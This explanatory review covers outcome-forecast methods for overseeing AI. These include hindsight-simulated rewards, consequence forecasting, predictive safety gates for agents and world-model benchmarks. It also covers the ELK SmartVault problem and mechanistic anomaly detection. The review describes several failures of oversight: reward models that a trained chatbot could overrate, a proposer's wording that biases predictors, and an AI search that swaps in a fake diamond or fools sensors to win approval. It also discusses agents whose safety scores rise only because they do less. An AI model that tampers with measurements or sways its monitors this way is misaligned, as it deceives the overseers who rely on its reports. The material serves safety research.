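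PPO trains the chatbot on scores from a reward model. The reward model learns from hindsight comparisons, but it scores each new answer from the prompt and answer alone, without a simulated outcome. Its score is therefore a prediction of how a judge with hindsight would rate the answer. These predictions were good enough in this experiment, but under heavier training the chatbot could learn to write answers that the reward model overrates, which is a form of selection error.

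Shopping also made the simulator's job unusually easy. It had to establish whether a given product had a given feature, which is close to looking up a fact. It also needed very little information about the plan, since the customer always decided to buy option A, B or C, or nothing. This is an extreme case of a structured plan, so the researchers could leave out the conversation without losing anything. Medical advice would be harder. A patient's recovery may depend on exactly what the chatbot said about doses and warning signs, so the simulator would need to see those words, which could influence its forecast. The chatbots in the experiment had no way to influence the simulator, so the experiment didn't test how well a simulator would hold up against a chatbot that did.

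Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) published *RLHS* in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, with the same main claims. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment or tried it with chatbots much more capable than Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model. Other researchers have taken up the general idea that a model should consider consequences. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) reports that safety-trained models rely too much on the surface wording of requests, and that training them on examples of reasoning about consequences made them harder to trick into harmful answers. It leaves rewards based on outcomes to future work. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), on models that take images as well as text, extends the usual mathematical description of a model's answer with a final state that represents the answer's physical or social consequence.

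### Simulated chains of events

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) applies simulation to advice with less clear-cut consequences, on subjects such as economic policy. A language model first drafts an answer to a user's request. An event model, which can be any language model that is reasonably good at predicting what leads to what, then reads the request and the draft and lists events that could result. Next it lists what could follow from each of those events, and so on, one level at a time. Each event gets a likelihood and a severity (low, medium or high) and a time frame (days, months or years). The search stops at a set depth, or when all the new events are unlikely.

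The system then takes the events that rank highest on likelihood and severity and identifies groups they would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities. The event model describes how each group would fare and what would worry its members, and the original model uses these descriptions to rewrite its draft. Developers can run this process for every question, which is slow, or use DPO to train the model to give answers like the rewritten ones directly. Sun and colleagues used 12,000 prompts for this training.

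As with hindsight simulation, part of the appeal is that the predictor doesn't need good values. Sun and colleagues argue that the event model need not be aligned or able to judge whether an answer is safe, because it only predicts what would happen and makes no decisions. But the pipeline has no separate judge, because the model that wrote the draft also decides what to do about the forecast. And the event model reads the whole draft, including any sales talk.

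The researchers compared the rewritten answers with answers from other methods on three sets of harmful or risky requests, using 100 from each set. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair. The drafting model was a 13-billion-parameter "uncensored" version of the open model Vicuna, and the event model was GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the share of comparisons that the simulation method won, with the share it lost in brackets.

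| Rival method | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step before answering | 95% (1%) | 83% (9%) | 61% (28%) |
| Writing several answers and keeping the best | 95% (2%) | 77% (13%) | 52% (31%) |
| Debate among several models | 92% (2%) | 76% (14%) | 54% (25%) |

An uncensored model has a lot of room for improvement. When GPT-4o-mini did both the drafting and the forecasting, the method still won 99% of comparisons on AdvBench. But it won only 61% to 71% on SafeRLHF and 50% to 55% on WildGuardMix, where it lost about 40%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a well-trained commercial model may already account for many consequences without a separate forecast. The version trained with DPO also beat its rivals on all three sets, with more ties.

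They also wrote a test of 100 requests that look harmless but could lead to harm if someone acted on the answer. Their method was over 20% better than the alternatives at recognising these requests. The labels may favour the method, because the annotators worked from chains of consequences drafted by a language model, and the method bases its verdicts on the same kind of chains.

None of this measures whether the advice was true or whether following it would leave anyone better off. GPT-4o compared the written answers, so even the final test of this consequence-based method scored text. A long passage about lawsuits and public anger may also make a model more cautious whether or not the forecast is any good. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that safety gains in AI agents could persist even after the researchers altered the predictions, so the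 agents were not necessarily using what the predictions contained. Sun and colleagues did not run a comparable check with scrambled or irrelevant events. The concern that a model may respond to the passage's tone or length applies less to the shopping experiment, where the judge learned a specific fact about a specific purchase.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on a version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A user leading a team of car engineers asks for software that detects an emissions test and temporarily changes how the engine runs. The system's first draft helps with this. The event model then predicts a legal investigation and a public outcry, and the rewritten answer strongly advises against the plan. The researchers left out names and dates so that the model would not just recall the real case. It is hard to know how well this worked, because a model can recognise the scheme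 without the company's name and can have learned from the many accounts of the scandal that cheating on emissions tests ends badly.

In another of their examples, the answer was bad even though the forecast was reasonable. A user planning to rob a convenience store asked how long to keep his cousin waiting in the car. The event model identified the people the robbery would hurt, and the rewritten answer urged the user to reconsider but also recommended keeping the wait as short as possible. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the drafting model's limited understanding of the feedback.

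Sun and colleagues attribute the weak results on WildGuardMix to the event model. Many requests in that set hide a harmful aim inside a long, innocent-looking story, and they found that such stories interfered with the model's forecasts. The people who wrote those requests were trying to get past a chatbot's refusals, not to disrupt forecasts.

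## How reliable are the forecasts, and can a plan's wording change them?

In 2026, researchers repeatedly measured how inaccurate forecasts ordinarily are, but their tests of whether a proposer's wording can change a forecast have been much less direct.

### Forecasts as a safety check

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, by Weixiang Zhao and colleagues at Harbin Institute of Technology, tests whether forecasts can make AI agents safer. Four language models acted as agents in two environments. In HarnessAudit, agents do digital work, such as publishing a report, under rules on which tools, files and information they may use. In IS-Bench, they do simulated household chores.

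Each agent worked in three settings. With no prediction, it acted without a forecast. With advisory predictions, it could ask a predictor what an action would lead to, but was free to ignore the answer. With binding predictions, a gate checked each eligible action, blocked it if the predicted outcome looked too risky, and made the agent propose another. In the main comparison, the predictor was the same language model as the agent. The table shows the HarnessAudit scores, which run from 0 to 100.

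| Agent | Safety: none, advisory, binding | Task completion: none, advisory, binding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81, 73.40, 85.10 | 83.63, 84.42, 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51, 70.12, 72.20 | 88.07, 88.21, 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41, 62.54, 74.50 | 85.69, 84.22, 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51, 75.12, 78.29 | 89.81, 83.31, 85.15 |

Binding forecasts made all four agents safer on digital work, but they lowered task completion by 4.66 points for GPT-5.6-Terra and 8.43 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. They also used 6.31 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as acting without forecasts. In the household tasks, binding forecasts raised the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe only for Gemini-3.7-Flash, from 20.38% to 32.98%. The share fell for the other three agents.

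Advisory forecasts mostly changed agents' actions without making the agents safer. On the digital tasks, agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of runs and changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations. These changes corrected an unsafe action in at most 20% of recorded cases.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts on their own, by having seven models predict from recorded runs whether the current action, or one a few steps later, would break a rule. A predictor could be right most of the time and still miss many risks. If 10 of 100 actions break a rule and the predictor flags only 2 of them, with no false alarms, it is right 92% of the time. Its recall, the share of real risks it catches, is only 20%.

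For several models, recall dropped sharply when they predicted beyond the current action, while accuracy stayed fairly steady. Later steps are especially hard to predict in this test because the right answer depends on what the agent went on to do, which the predictor also has to guess. A plan that sets out all its steps in advance would remove some of that guesswork.

The researchers deliberately reversed the predictor's verdicts for Qwen3.5-27B, so that the gate blocked actions forecast to be safe and allowed those forecast to be risky. The safety score rose from 85.1 with normal forecasts to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. The most likely explanation is that most actions in these tasks are harmless, so the reversed gate stopped nearly everything, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence of good forecasts unless the agent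 also completes its tasks. Some of GLM-5.3-Flash's gain in the table may have come from doing less.

In another test, the gate kept its correct verdicts, but the agent received unrelated text in place of the explanation. Safety was 3.46 points higher than with normal feedback and completion 10.49 points lower, presumably because the agent was told that an action was blocked but not how to fix it. The researchers also replaced the forecasts with real trials, running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment to see exactly what it would do. Safety was 84.7, about the same as with forecasts, because agents still broke rules later in the task.

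When an agent's training includes forecasting, better task results also don't show that its forecasts have improved. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, rewarded a small language model for predicting what it would see next in a text game about household tasks. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 11.48% to 37.30%. They then repeated the training using real observations from unrelated moments in the game as the targets. Prediction accuracy was 27.25%, compared with 57.00% for correct targets, yet the success rate was still 34.55%. Even random rewards raised it to 30.41%. The training seems to have taught the model to consider more options and repeat itself less, whether or not it learned anything true about the game.

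### How well language models simulate an environment

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts directly. Each of its 1,632 tasks gives a model the history of an interaction, for example with a database or a game, followed by one more action. The model has to predict what the environment would return, and the researchers ran the action to get the right answer. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 49.57% of the tasks, and the next best passed 28.13%. The researchers work for Patronus AI, whose own predictor came second to last.

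On average, models passed 43.49% of tasks in which the action changed nothing, such as looking up a record, but only 5.10% of tasks in which the action changed something it didn't name. Flood plans often have such unnamed effects. A levee, for example, may send more water to a downstream village that the plan never mentions.

The low figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. One wrong value was enough to fail a task, and nearly all the tasks with spreading effects also involved long histories, which are difficult on their own. Four Claude models refused many tasks because of their safety filters, and the researchers counted those refusals as failures.

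Forecast scores depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduces a language model trained specifically to simulate environments. In its developers' own tests, the version with 397 billion parameters scored 67.12 on average. The version with 35 billion parameters passed only 14.46% of GlobeBench.

Errors are more worrying if they consistently make plans look better than they are. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) reports a case in which an ordinary language model was told to simulate a game of household tasks, without special training. An agent succeeded 97% of the time in the simulation, but the same actions succeeded 3% of the time when the researchers replayed them in the real game. The simulator had accepted actions that the game doesn't allow and continued as if they had worked.

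A judge who saw only the simulated outcomes would have approved almost every plan. The agent itself succeeded in 93% of tasks when it worked in the real game. A second simulator, which reconstructed the game's rules from recorded interactions, predicted slightly fewer successes and was far more accurate, with success rates of 88% in simulation and 85% on replay.

Predictors can do well in a narrow field with plenty of recorded results. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that reads a machine-learning program and forecasts what it will print when run, including errors and final scores. The predictor learned from 497,056 recorded runs. It matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, while the better of two much larger general models managed 41.1%. The new programs addressed the same 17 tasks as the training programs, so this is evidence about new solutions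 to familiar problems. The system also runs a program for real when the predictor's confidence is low. A river town has no records of half a million relocations to learn from, and it can't relocate a neighbourhood as a trial.

### Forecasting what happens if someone acts

AI systems are close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about real events. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the 20 April 2026 ranking from ForecastBench, a running comparison of forecasters. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, scored 70.9, and the best AI entry scored 67.9. But the two highest AI entries also used a crowd's forecasts, which won't exist for a plan that an AI has just written.

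Judging a plan also requires a conditional forecast, a prediction of what would happen if someone carried it out. Real events are a poor test of such forecasts because nobody sees what the rejected plans would have led to. Simulated worlds avoid this problem because researchers can save a game, change one thing, and play on from both versions.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested yes-or-no forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. It used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Nine models averaged 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead and 0.264 on questions 210 turns ahead, so at the longer range they did slightly worse than always answering 50%.

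Forecasts of extreme outcomes were also poor. A model gave ranges for how much money a civilisation would have, including a low figure that the true amount should fall below only 10% of the time. At the longest horizons, it fell below that figure about half the time. A town that rejects any plan with more than a 5% chance of disaster would get little protection from forecasts like these.

The best evidence on "if we do X" comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, who also used Freeciv. They altered saved games in eleven ways, such as adding money to a treasury or changing how one civilisation feels about another, and compared the altered game with an unaltered copy. Eleven language models forecast both versions, so the difference between a model's two forecasts was its prediction of the effect. The researchers scored the size of this effect as follows:

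capture = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − real effect|) / (sum of |real effect|)

Capture is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a forecast of no effect. If a change adds 10 units of production and a model predicts 25, the error is 15 and capture is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. But all eleven had negative capture in the main setting, so they would have done better by predicting that nothing would change. Claude Opus 5 scored best, at −0.08, and nine models scored below −0.3. Chance events in the game limit even an ideal forecaster to about 0.39, but they can't explain a negative score. Among forecasts that got the direction right, 17% to 35% predicted an effect more than twice the real size.

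A model could be good at ordinary forecasting and still do badly here. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at predicting how quantities such as cities and money would develop, but its capture was −0.25.

An outcome score based on such forecasts might separate a helpful plan from a harmful one, but it would be unreliable for choosing between two plans that both help. Forecasts for unfamiliar plans are likely to be even less reliable. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts on simulated systems with known effects, every model forecast well on futures that repeated known patterns and much worse on novel ones.

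### How wording can change a forecast

Withholding the proposal text from the judge achieves little if the predictor reads it. In the flood example, relocation ranks above the levee once the predictor's estimated probability of a good resettlement rises from 0.6 to just over 0.73. If the words "eager to leave" in the plan raise it that far, they change the verdict even though the judge never sees them.

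The size of this leak for any plan is the difference between two scores:

leak = outcome score when the predictor reads the actions and the proposal text − outcome score when it reads the actions alone

A plan's description should sometimes influence the forecast, because the text may contain real evidence. If the proposer cites a survey in which most residents want to move, the forecast ought to change. But a predictor may respond similarly to a confident adjective.

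The most direct evidence on whether a plan's wording can change the forecasts comes from Sun and colleagues' experiment, where long stories disrupted the event model. But they did not vary the description while keeping the plan fixed. Most other evidence concerns how language models answer questions.

*FramingQA* (2026) added misleading premises and slanted phrasing to questions about law, medicine, finance and simulated robots. Models that were accurate on each version of a question did not necessarily answer every version the same way, although the facts were the same. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), which covers African-language content, assertive wording shifted answers by 20 to 42 percentage points, depending on the prompt. The relocation plan in the example needed a shift of only about 13 points to win, but forecasting is a different task from answering questions, and wording could affect it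 less.

*CivWorldBench* comes closer to testing whether a plan's wording can change its forecast. It paired each real change with a placebo, which the prompt described in the same way but which had little or no relevant effect on the game. Overall, the models' forecasts moved about as much for placebos as for real changes. Mentioning a change seems to have been enough to move the forecast, regardless of what the change would do. A proposer could exploit this without lying by filling a plan with measures that sound significant.

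In a similar check, Lee and colleagues found much less cause for concern. Adding an "if" clause with no real content to questions for Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed its Brier score (0.165 with the clause, 0.169 without). The placebos may explain the difference, since an empty clause gives the model nothing to react to, while a small gift of gold or a minor change of attitude sounds like it might matter. Lee and colleagues also ran this check on only one model, and they describe their conditional forecasts as a demonstration.

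These effects of wording are all accidental, but *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) found that people can also mislead predictors deliberately, with a success rate of up to 95% for some weaknesses.

### Keeping the wording out

The simplest remedy is to give the predictor the plan's actions without the written description. In MLE-World, the predictor receives the program and a summary of the data, but no explanation of why the program is good. Programs can contain comments in ordinary language, so a careful designer would remove those too.

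Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested how much an exact description of actions helps a planner, using small artificial systems of 10 or 20 connected variables. The planner forecast the effect of setting one or two variables and rejected any action that looked unsafe. Some of its predictors treated an action as another input. Madapathi then gave these predictors the action in its exact form, by fixing the chosen variable at its new value and having them predict the rest. On a scale where 0 matches a planner that knows the true system and 1 matches one that ignores the action, the score for unsafe choices fell from 0.49 to 0.38 for one predictor and from 0.45 to 0.36 for another.

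Part of the predictors' error therefore came from how they handled actions, and a designer can remove that part without improving the predictor's knowledge. The remaining gap was still large. The experiment involved no language, so it shows that structured actions can make forecasts more accurate, but not how much they reduce the influence of persuasive wording.

If a plan has to be written in prose, its designer can check whether paraphrases get the same forecast. Another model rewrites the plan several times, the predictor forecasts each version, and the designer distrusts the score if the forecasts differ widely. This check can expose severe instability. In one test in *AfriSyCo*, a small model picked a particular answer 70.8% of the time with one wording of a prompt and 4.2% of the time with another.

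But a paraphrase usually keeps the claims of the original. If every version describes the residents as keen to move, the forecasts may agree closely and all be too high. Rewriting questions in a conversational style also did not remove a different kind of slant in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), where seven language models gave different advice when the same odds appeared as gains or as losses. A better check would also delete the proposer's claims about how people will react, one at a time, to see which ones the forecast depends on. Someone could then look for evidence on those claims.

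Asking the same predictor for several estimates is less dependable. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) measured how strongly irrelevant numbers in a prompt pulled models' estimates. Asking for several estimates instead of one lowered the index of this pull from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3 but raised it from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss. A designer would need to test the method on the particular predictor before relying on it.

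Better background knowledge gave the largest measured improvement. Li, Yu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a manual of the game's rules, regularities from 447 other games and some tools. This help raised its selectivity from −0.02 to 0.86, where 1 means no reaction to placebos and 0 means reacting to them as much as to real changes. Its capture rose from −0.60 to 0.13. A predictor that knows how a system works seems to have less need to rely on a plan's wording. However, few subjects outside games have a complete rule book, and the regularities came from hundreds of replays of similar worlds.

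### When the predictor shares the proposer's blind spots

Removing a plan's written description doesn't correct mistakes that the proposer and the predictor share. If both learned about relocation mainly from reports by planners who were proud of their schemes, the proposer may sincerely expect residents to move, and the predictor may agree.

Suppose a proposer overlooks a serious flaw in one plan out of ten, and the predictor misses one flaw in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, a flaw gets past both in one plan out of a hundred. If they always miss the same flaws, that rises to one in ten, and the predictor adds nothing. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a simulation is useful evidence about a system only if it is sufficiently independent of that system, and they warn that shared data and shared internal representations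 lead to shared failures.

The obvious remedy is to use a different model as the predictor. Zhao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-27B as the agent on the digital tasks. Binding forecasts from the agent's own model had raised its safety score by 8.29 points, compared with 2.73 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash was the predictor and 3.71 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was.

This result is disappointing, but it is only weak evidence against using an independent predictor. The agent's score without any forecasts varied by about two points between the comparisons, which gives a sense of the noise. The predictors may also have differed in skill or in how readily they called an action risky, and the inverted forecasts had already shown that blocking more actions can raise the safety score. The experiment didn't measure whether a different predictor caught flaws that the agent's own model missed.

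A model from another company may not be very independent, since developers train on much of the same public text. GlobeBench allows a rough check. If its 20 models' failures had been unrelated, their individual pass rates imply that all 20 would have failed the same task about 17 times in 1,632. They all failed on 631. Much of this overlap must come from tasks that are hard for any predictor, and models can fail the same task with different wrong answers. But a designer who swaps one language model for another shouldn't assume that the new one will correctly predict what the old one got wrong. A physics-based river simulator would probably be a more independent check on the levee than a second language model.

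## Can a forecast look good when the predicted world is bad?

A predictor can mislead the judge even when all its forecasts are correct, because it may forecast only part of what happens. Suppose the river town's predictor learned to forecast the readings of a single river gauge, and one plan moves that gauge to higher ground. The predictor correctly forecasts low readings for decades, so the judge rates the plan highly even though the streets still flood.

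In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through this problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit that Christiano founded, published the report.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault holds a diamond. It has a camera and many devices that can stop a burglar if operated correctly. The owner can't operate them, so an AI system does. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. People rate examples of this footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then evaluates many action sequences and carries out the one with the highest predicted rating.

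This pipeline contains no proposal text at all, so nobody can persuade the judge with a description. But some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If people give a high rating whenever they see the diamond, the score of a plan p is

P(diamond on camera | p) = P(on camera and in the vault | p) + P(on camera but gone | p)

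The owner wants a high probability that the diamond is on camera and in the vault. The search scores each plan by adding that probability to the probability that the diamond appears on camera but is gone. Suppose locking the door keeps the diamond safe with probability 0.90, and the camera would show any theft that got past the lock. This plan scores 0.90 + 0 = 0.90. If swapping the diamond for a good fake fools the camera with probability 0.99, that plan scores 0 + 0.99 = 0.99, and the search picks the swap.

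Making the predictor more accurate doesn't help and may make things worse, because a poor predictor can't predict which fakes would look real on camera.

Christiano and colleagues use the diamond as a stand-in for human welfare. Footage of people living pleasant lives could come from a camera pointed at a video, or from actors trained to look happy. A judge who relied on the predicted footage would approve of both.

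### Asking about what the camera misses

To predict that the camera will show a diamond after the swap, the predictor has to take the swap into account somehow. Its latent state therefore contains the fact the owner needs, even though the footage never shows it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report such facts.

The proposed fix is a reporter, an extra part of the model that answers questions in ordinary language. It uses the same internal computation that the predictor uses to work out what is happening. The owner watches the predicted footage and asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

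The reporter is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only when they know what happened. Christiano and colleagues start by letting a weak AI operate the vault, so that its attempts at tampering are obvious to anyone watching. They train the reporter on questions about recordings of the vault, hoping it will also answer honestly about plans that people can't follow.

One model in the robot system FOREWARN is close to a reporter, because it describes latent states in words. But it learned from recordings in which people could see what the robot did, so we can't infer from its success how it would handle a fact that no camera recorded.

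### Two reporters that fit the same data

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor's knowledge as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow means that the probabilities of one variable depend on the value of another. If you fix the variables you know, you can calculate the probabilities of the rest. The predictor's net includes the action sequence, the earlier footage, the later footage and many variables in between, some perhaps as detailed as the voltage on a particular wire.

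People have their own, simpler net. One of its variables might be the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may have no such variable and may instead record what is at every point in space.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, translates the predictor's variables into the ones humans use. It searches the points in space for the diamond, finds it in the robber's pack and reports that it is there. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from seeing them.

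A small calculation shows how far apart their answers can be. Suppose a person watching the vault thinks the diamond has a 0.9 chance of surviving the night, and that only one theft in a thousand would leave a diamond on camera. If the footage shows a diamond, the person's probability that it is safe becomes

0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9999

The human simulator gives this answer for the fake diamond, even though the predictor's own net puts the real one outside the building.

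In the training data, people always know what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and training doesn't favor either. If the people labelling the data make a few mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

The table shows the two plans again. With a reporter, a plan scores only when the camera shows the diamond and the reporter confirms that it is there.

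| Plan | Diamond really safe | Score from footage alone | Score with direct translator | Score with human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Swap in a fake | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

With the human simulator, the swap wins again. Asking it about the footage amounts to asking the fooled judge for a second opinion.

### More sensors

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more sensors, such as a second camera that watches the first, but they don't want to depend on this because a capable enough search may find a plan that fools every sensor at once. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the report, gives a simple example in which two cameras detect the colour of whatever is in front of them and a pressure plate under the diamond measures weight. A robot can get the right readings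 by pushing diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight onto the plate.

A person who inspects the vault is also a sensor. In the worst case Christiano and colleagues consider, the SmartVault and other AI systems incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report themselves.

Designers could also leave one sensor's readings out of the score and use them only to check the chosen plan. Fooling that sensor would then not raise a plan's score. But a very good fake might fool it anyway, and if the designers keep rejecting plans until one passes, the sensor has in effect become part of the score.

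Christiano and colleagues also object to putting the owner in an arms race with the vault's own AI, where the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from it.

### Richer training data

The reporter could learn from recordings that fool people, as long as somebody knows the truth about them. One person operates the vault and tries to trick an observer, then labels the recording with what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. The observer checks three others, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer, and training corrects it.

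But training could teach it to simulate a more careful observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter gets every recording right, but it still fails if the SmartVault uses a trick that no person would think of, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

Giving the operator AI assistants would extend the range of tricks in the data. But Christiano and colleagues argue that training a neural network may uncover some facts with far fewer resources than doing science. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second system might take far more resources to train. If so, people using assistants trained with resources similar to the predictor's would still not know some of what the predictor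 represents, and the reporter could simulate the best-informed people possible with those resources.

A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions, and have people adopt them. In the worst case, the resulting model has no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who used it could predict the footage very well but couldn't say whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the general problem of matching an AI's variables to human concepts.

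### Penalties on the reporter

Since behaviour in training may not separate the two reporters, designers could add a penalty, known as a regulariser, that favours one of them. If the predictor is simple, penalising complexity favours the direct translator, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. As the predictor grows, translating its variables into human ones can become more complicated while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the same penalty could end up favouring the human simulator.

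Penalising computation time looks more promising. The direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, whereas the human simulator has to reason through the human net to answer even one question. The penalty fails if reasoning like a person takes little computation in the training cases, but Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly designed dataset would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

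Another idea is to penalise reporters for relying on anything the predictor computes late. The predictor should compute the diamond's location before the footage of it, and the human simulator needs the footage. This penalty can fail if a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond for ever, and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can establish that the owner will believe the diamond is safe before it can establish whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that learns to stop once it has settled either question will answer "safe".

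In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports that the Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. One winning idea was to require the reporter's answers to change gradually. For example, a robber might put a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames and the camera doesn't record the movement. The human simulator then switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing about the robbery has changed.

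This penalty depends on the predictor representing similar situations in similar ways, which it may not do. If it stored its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" would barely change its latent state but would describe a very different world. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change sharply in response to a small change in the latent state, so the penalty could favour the human simulator.

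### How much the counterexamples prove

None of these counterexamples is evidence that a real reporter would learn to simulate people. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they rejected a proposal if they could describe one consistent situation in which it failed, however unlikely. They wrote that it is not obvious whether training would find an honest reporter or one that simulates people. Some people they spoke to expect that training on easy questions will be enough to produce honest answers to hard ones.

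They set such a strict standard because a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to replace it. However, the standard can reject a method that would have worked on every system anyone builds. In the report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of progress that would change the outlook within a year at 25%. According to the prize results, some counterexamples need an extra pessimistic assumption. One works only if a calculation that would otherwise require going through every possible world has a shortcut that takes little compute.

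The report sets a lower standard for the reporter, which needs to answer only questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, the reporter doesn't have to decide whether it counts as a real strawberry. Christiano and colleagues think this could be enough to use powerful AI safely, because people who are kept safe can work out the harder questions later.

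### Tests on real models

Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system produces the measurements people want without the result those measurements are meant to track, as in the SmartVault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides tests for methods of detecting it. The researchers thought much of the remaining work was possible with existing AI systems, and they listed training an AI policy and measuring success more directly among the next steps. Training a policy would be an important test, because a detector that works on a fixed set of examples may fail when a search selects plans that get past it.

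More recently, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tested language models for hidden knowledge. It adapts the Concealed Information Test, which looks for signs that a suspect recognises a detail of a crime, even if the suspect doesn't confess. The researchers used a probe, a tool that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), and it detected recognition of facts that the models were concealing. After "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, the signal fell to the level for unknown items, so the test could distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge.

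The method avoids part of the reporter's training problem because it doesn't require people to supply the truth. But detecting that a predictor recognises an item is much simpler than detecting a statement about the world. The predictor may recognise "diamond" equally well whether it forecasts that the diamond stays or goes.

Such methods are also hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of what a model knows. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) avoids this problem by using invented entities that no one had written about, so no model could have learned about them. If a method detects knowledge of these entities, it is wrong. A similar control for forecasts would need events that researchers know the predictor does or doesn't represent. They could arrange this in a small simulation but not in a forecast about a real town.

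*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier models built to test methods for extracting hidden knowledge gave it up too easily to be good tests. In the paper's own set-up, AI models look for security flaws in computer code. A strong model found about 98% of the easy flaws, and a weaker model standing in for a human reviewer found about 91%. On the hard flaws, the figures were about 71% and 8%. The researchers chose the hard flaws because the weaker model tended to miss them, so the gap isn't typical of all code. But it shows that a reviewer can look dependable on the cases it understands while missing nearly everything else, as can happen with the people who label the SmartVault's training data.

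*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and tells it how good the oversight is, in the hope that the model will use what it has learned about good evaluation to extend the pattern to an ideal evaluator at deployment. But as with the more careful observer in the SmartVault example, the model could extend the pattern by simulating an ever more competent person, and it would still miss whatever such a person couldn't infer from the evidence.

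### Looking for the normal reason

The Center's follow-up to the report proposes asking the predictor whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, instead of whether the diamond is safe. Normally, the picture is stable because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that stays in place. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture is still stable, but only because the robber made the fake match. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the test, because its atoms would be in place for a different reason.

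Researchers would first explain, from the predictor's internal workings, why it forecasts a diamond in cases without tampering. They would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast for a new plan. The Center calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The method would not require anyone to label cases that fool people, but it requires a precise definition of an explanation, and the Center had not found an adequate one.

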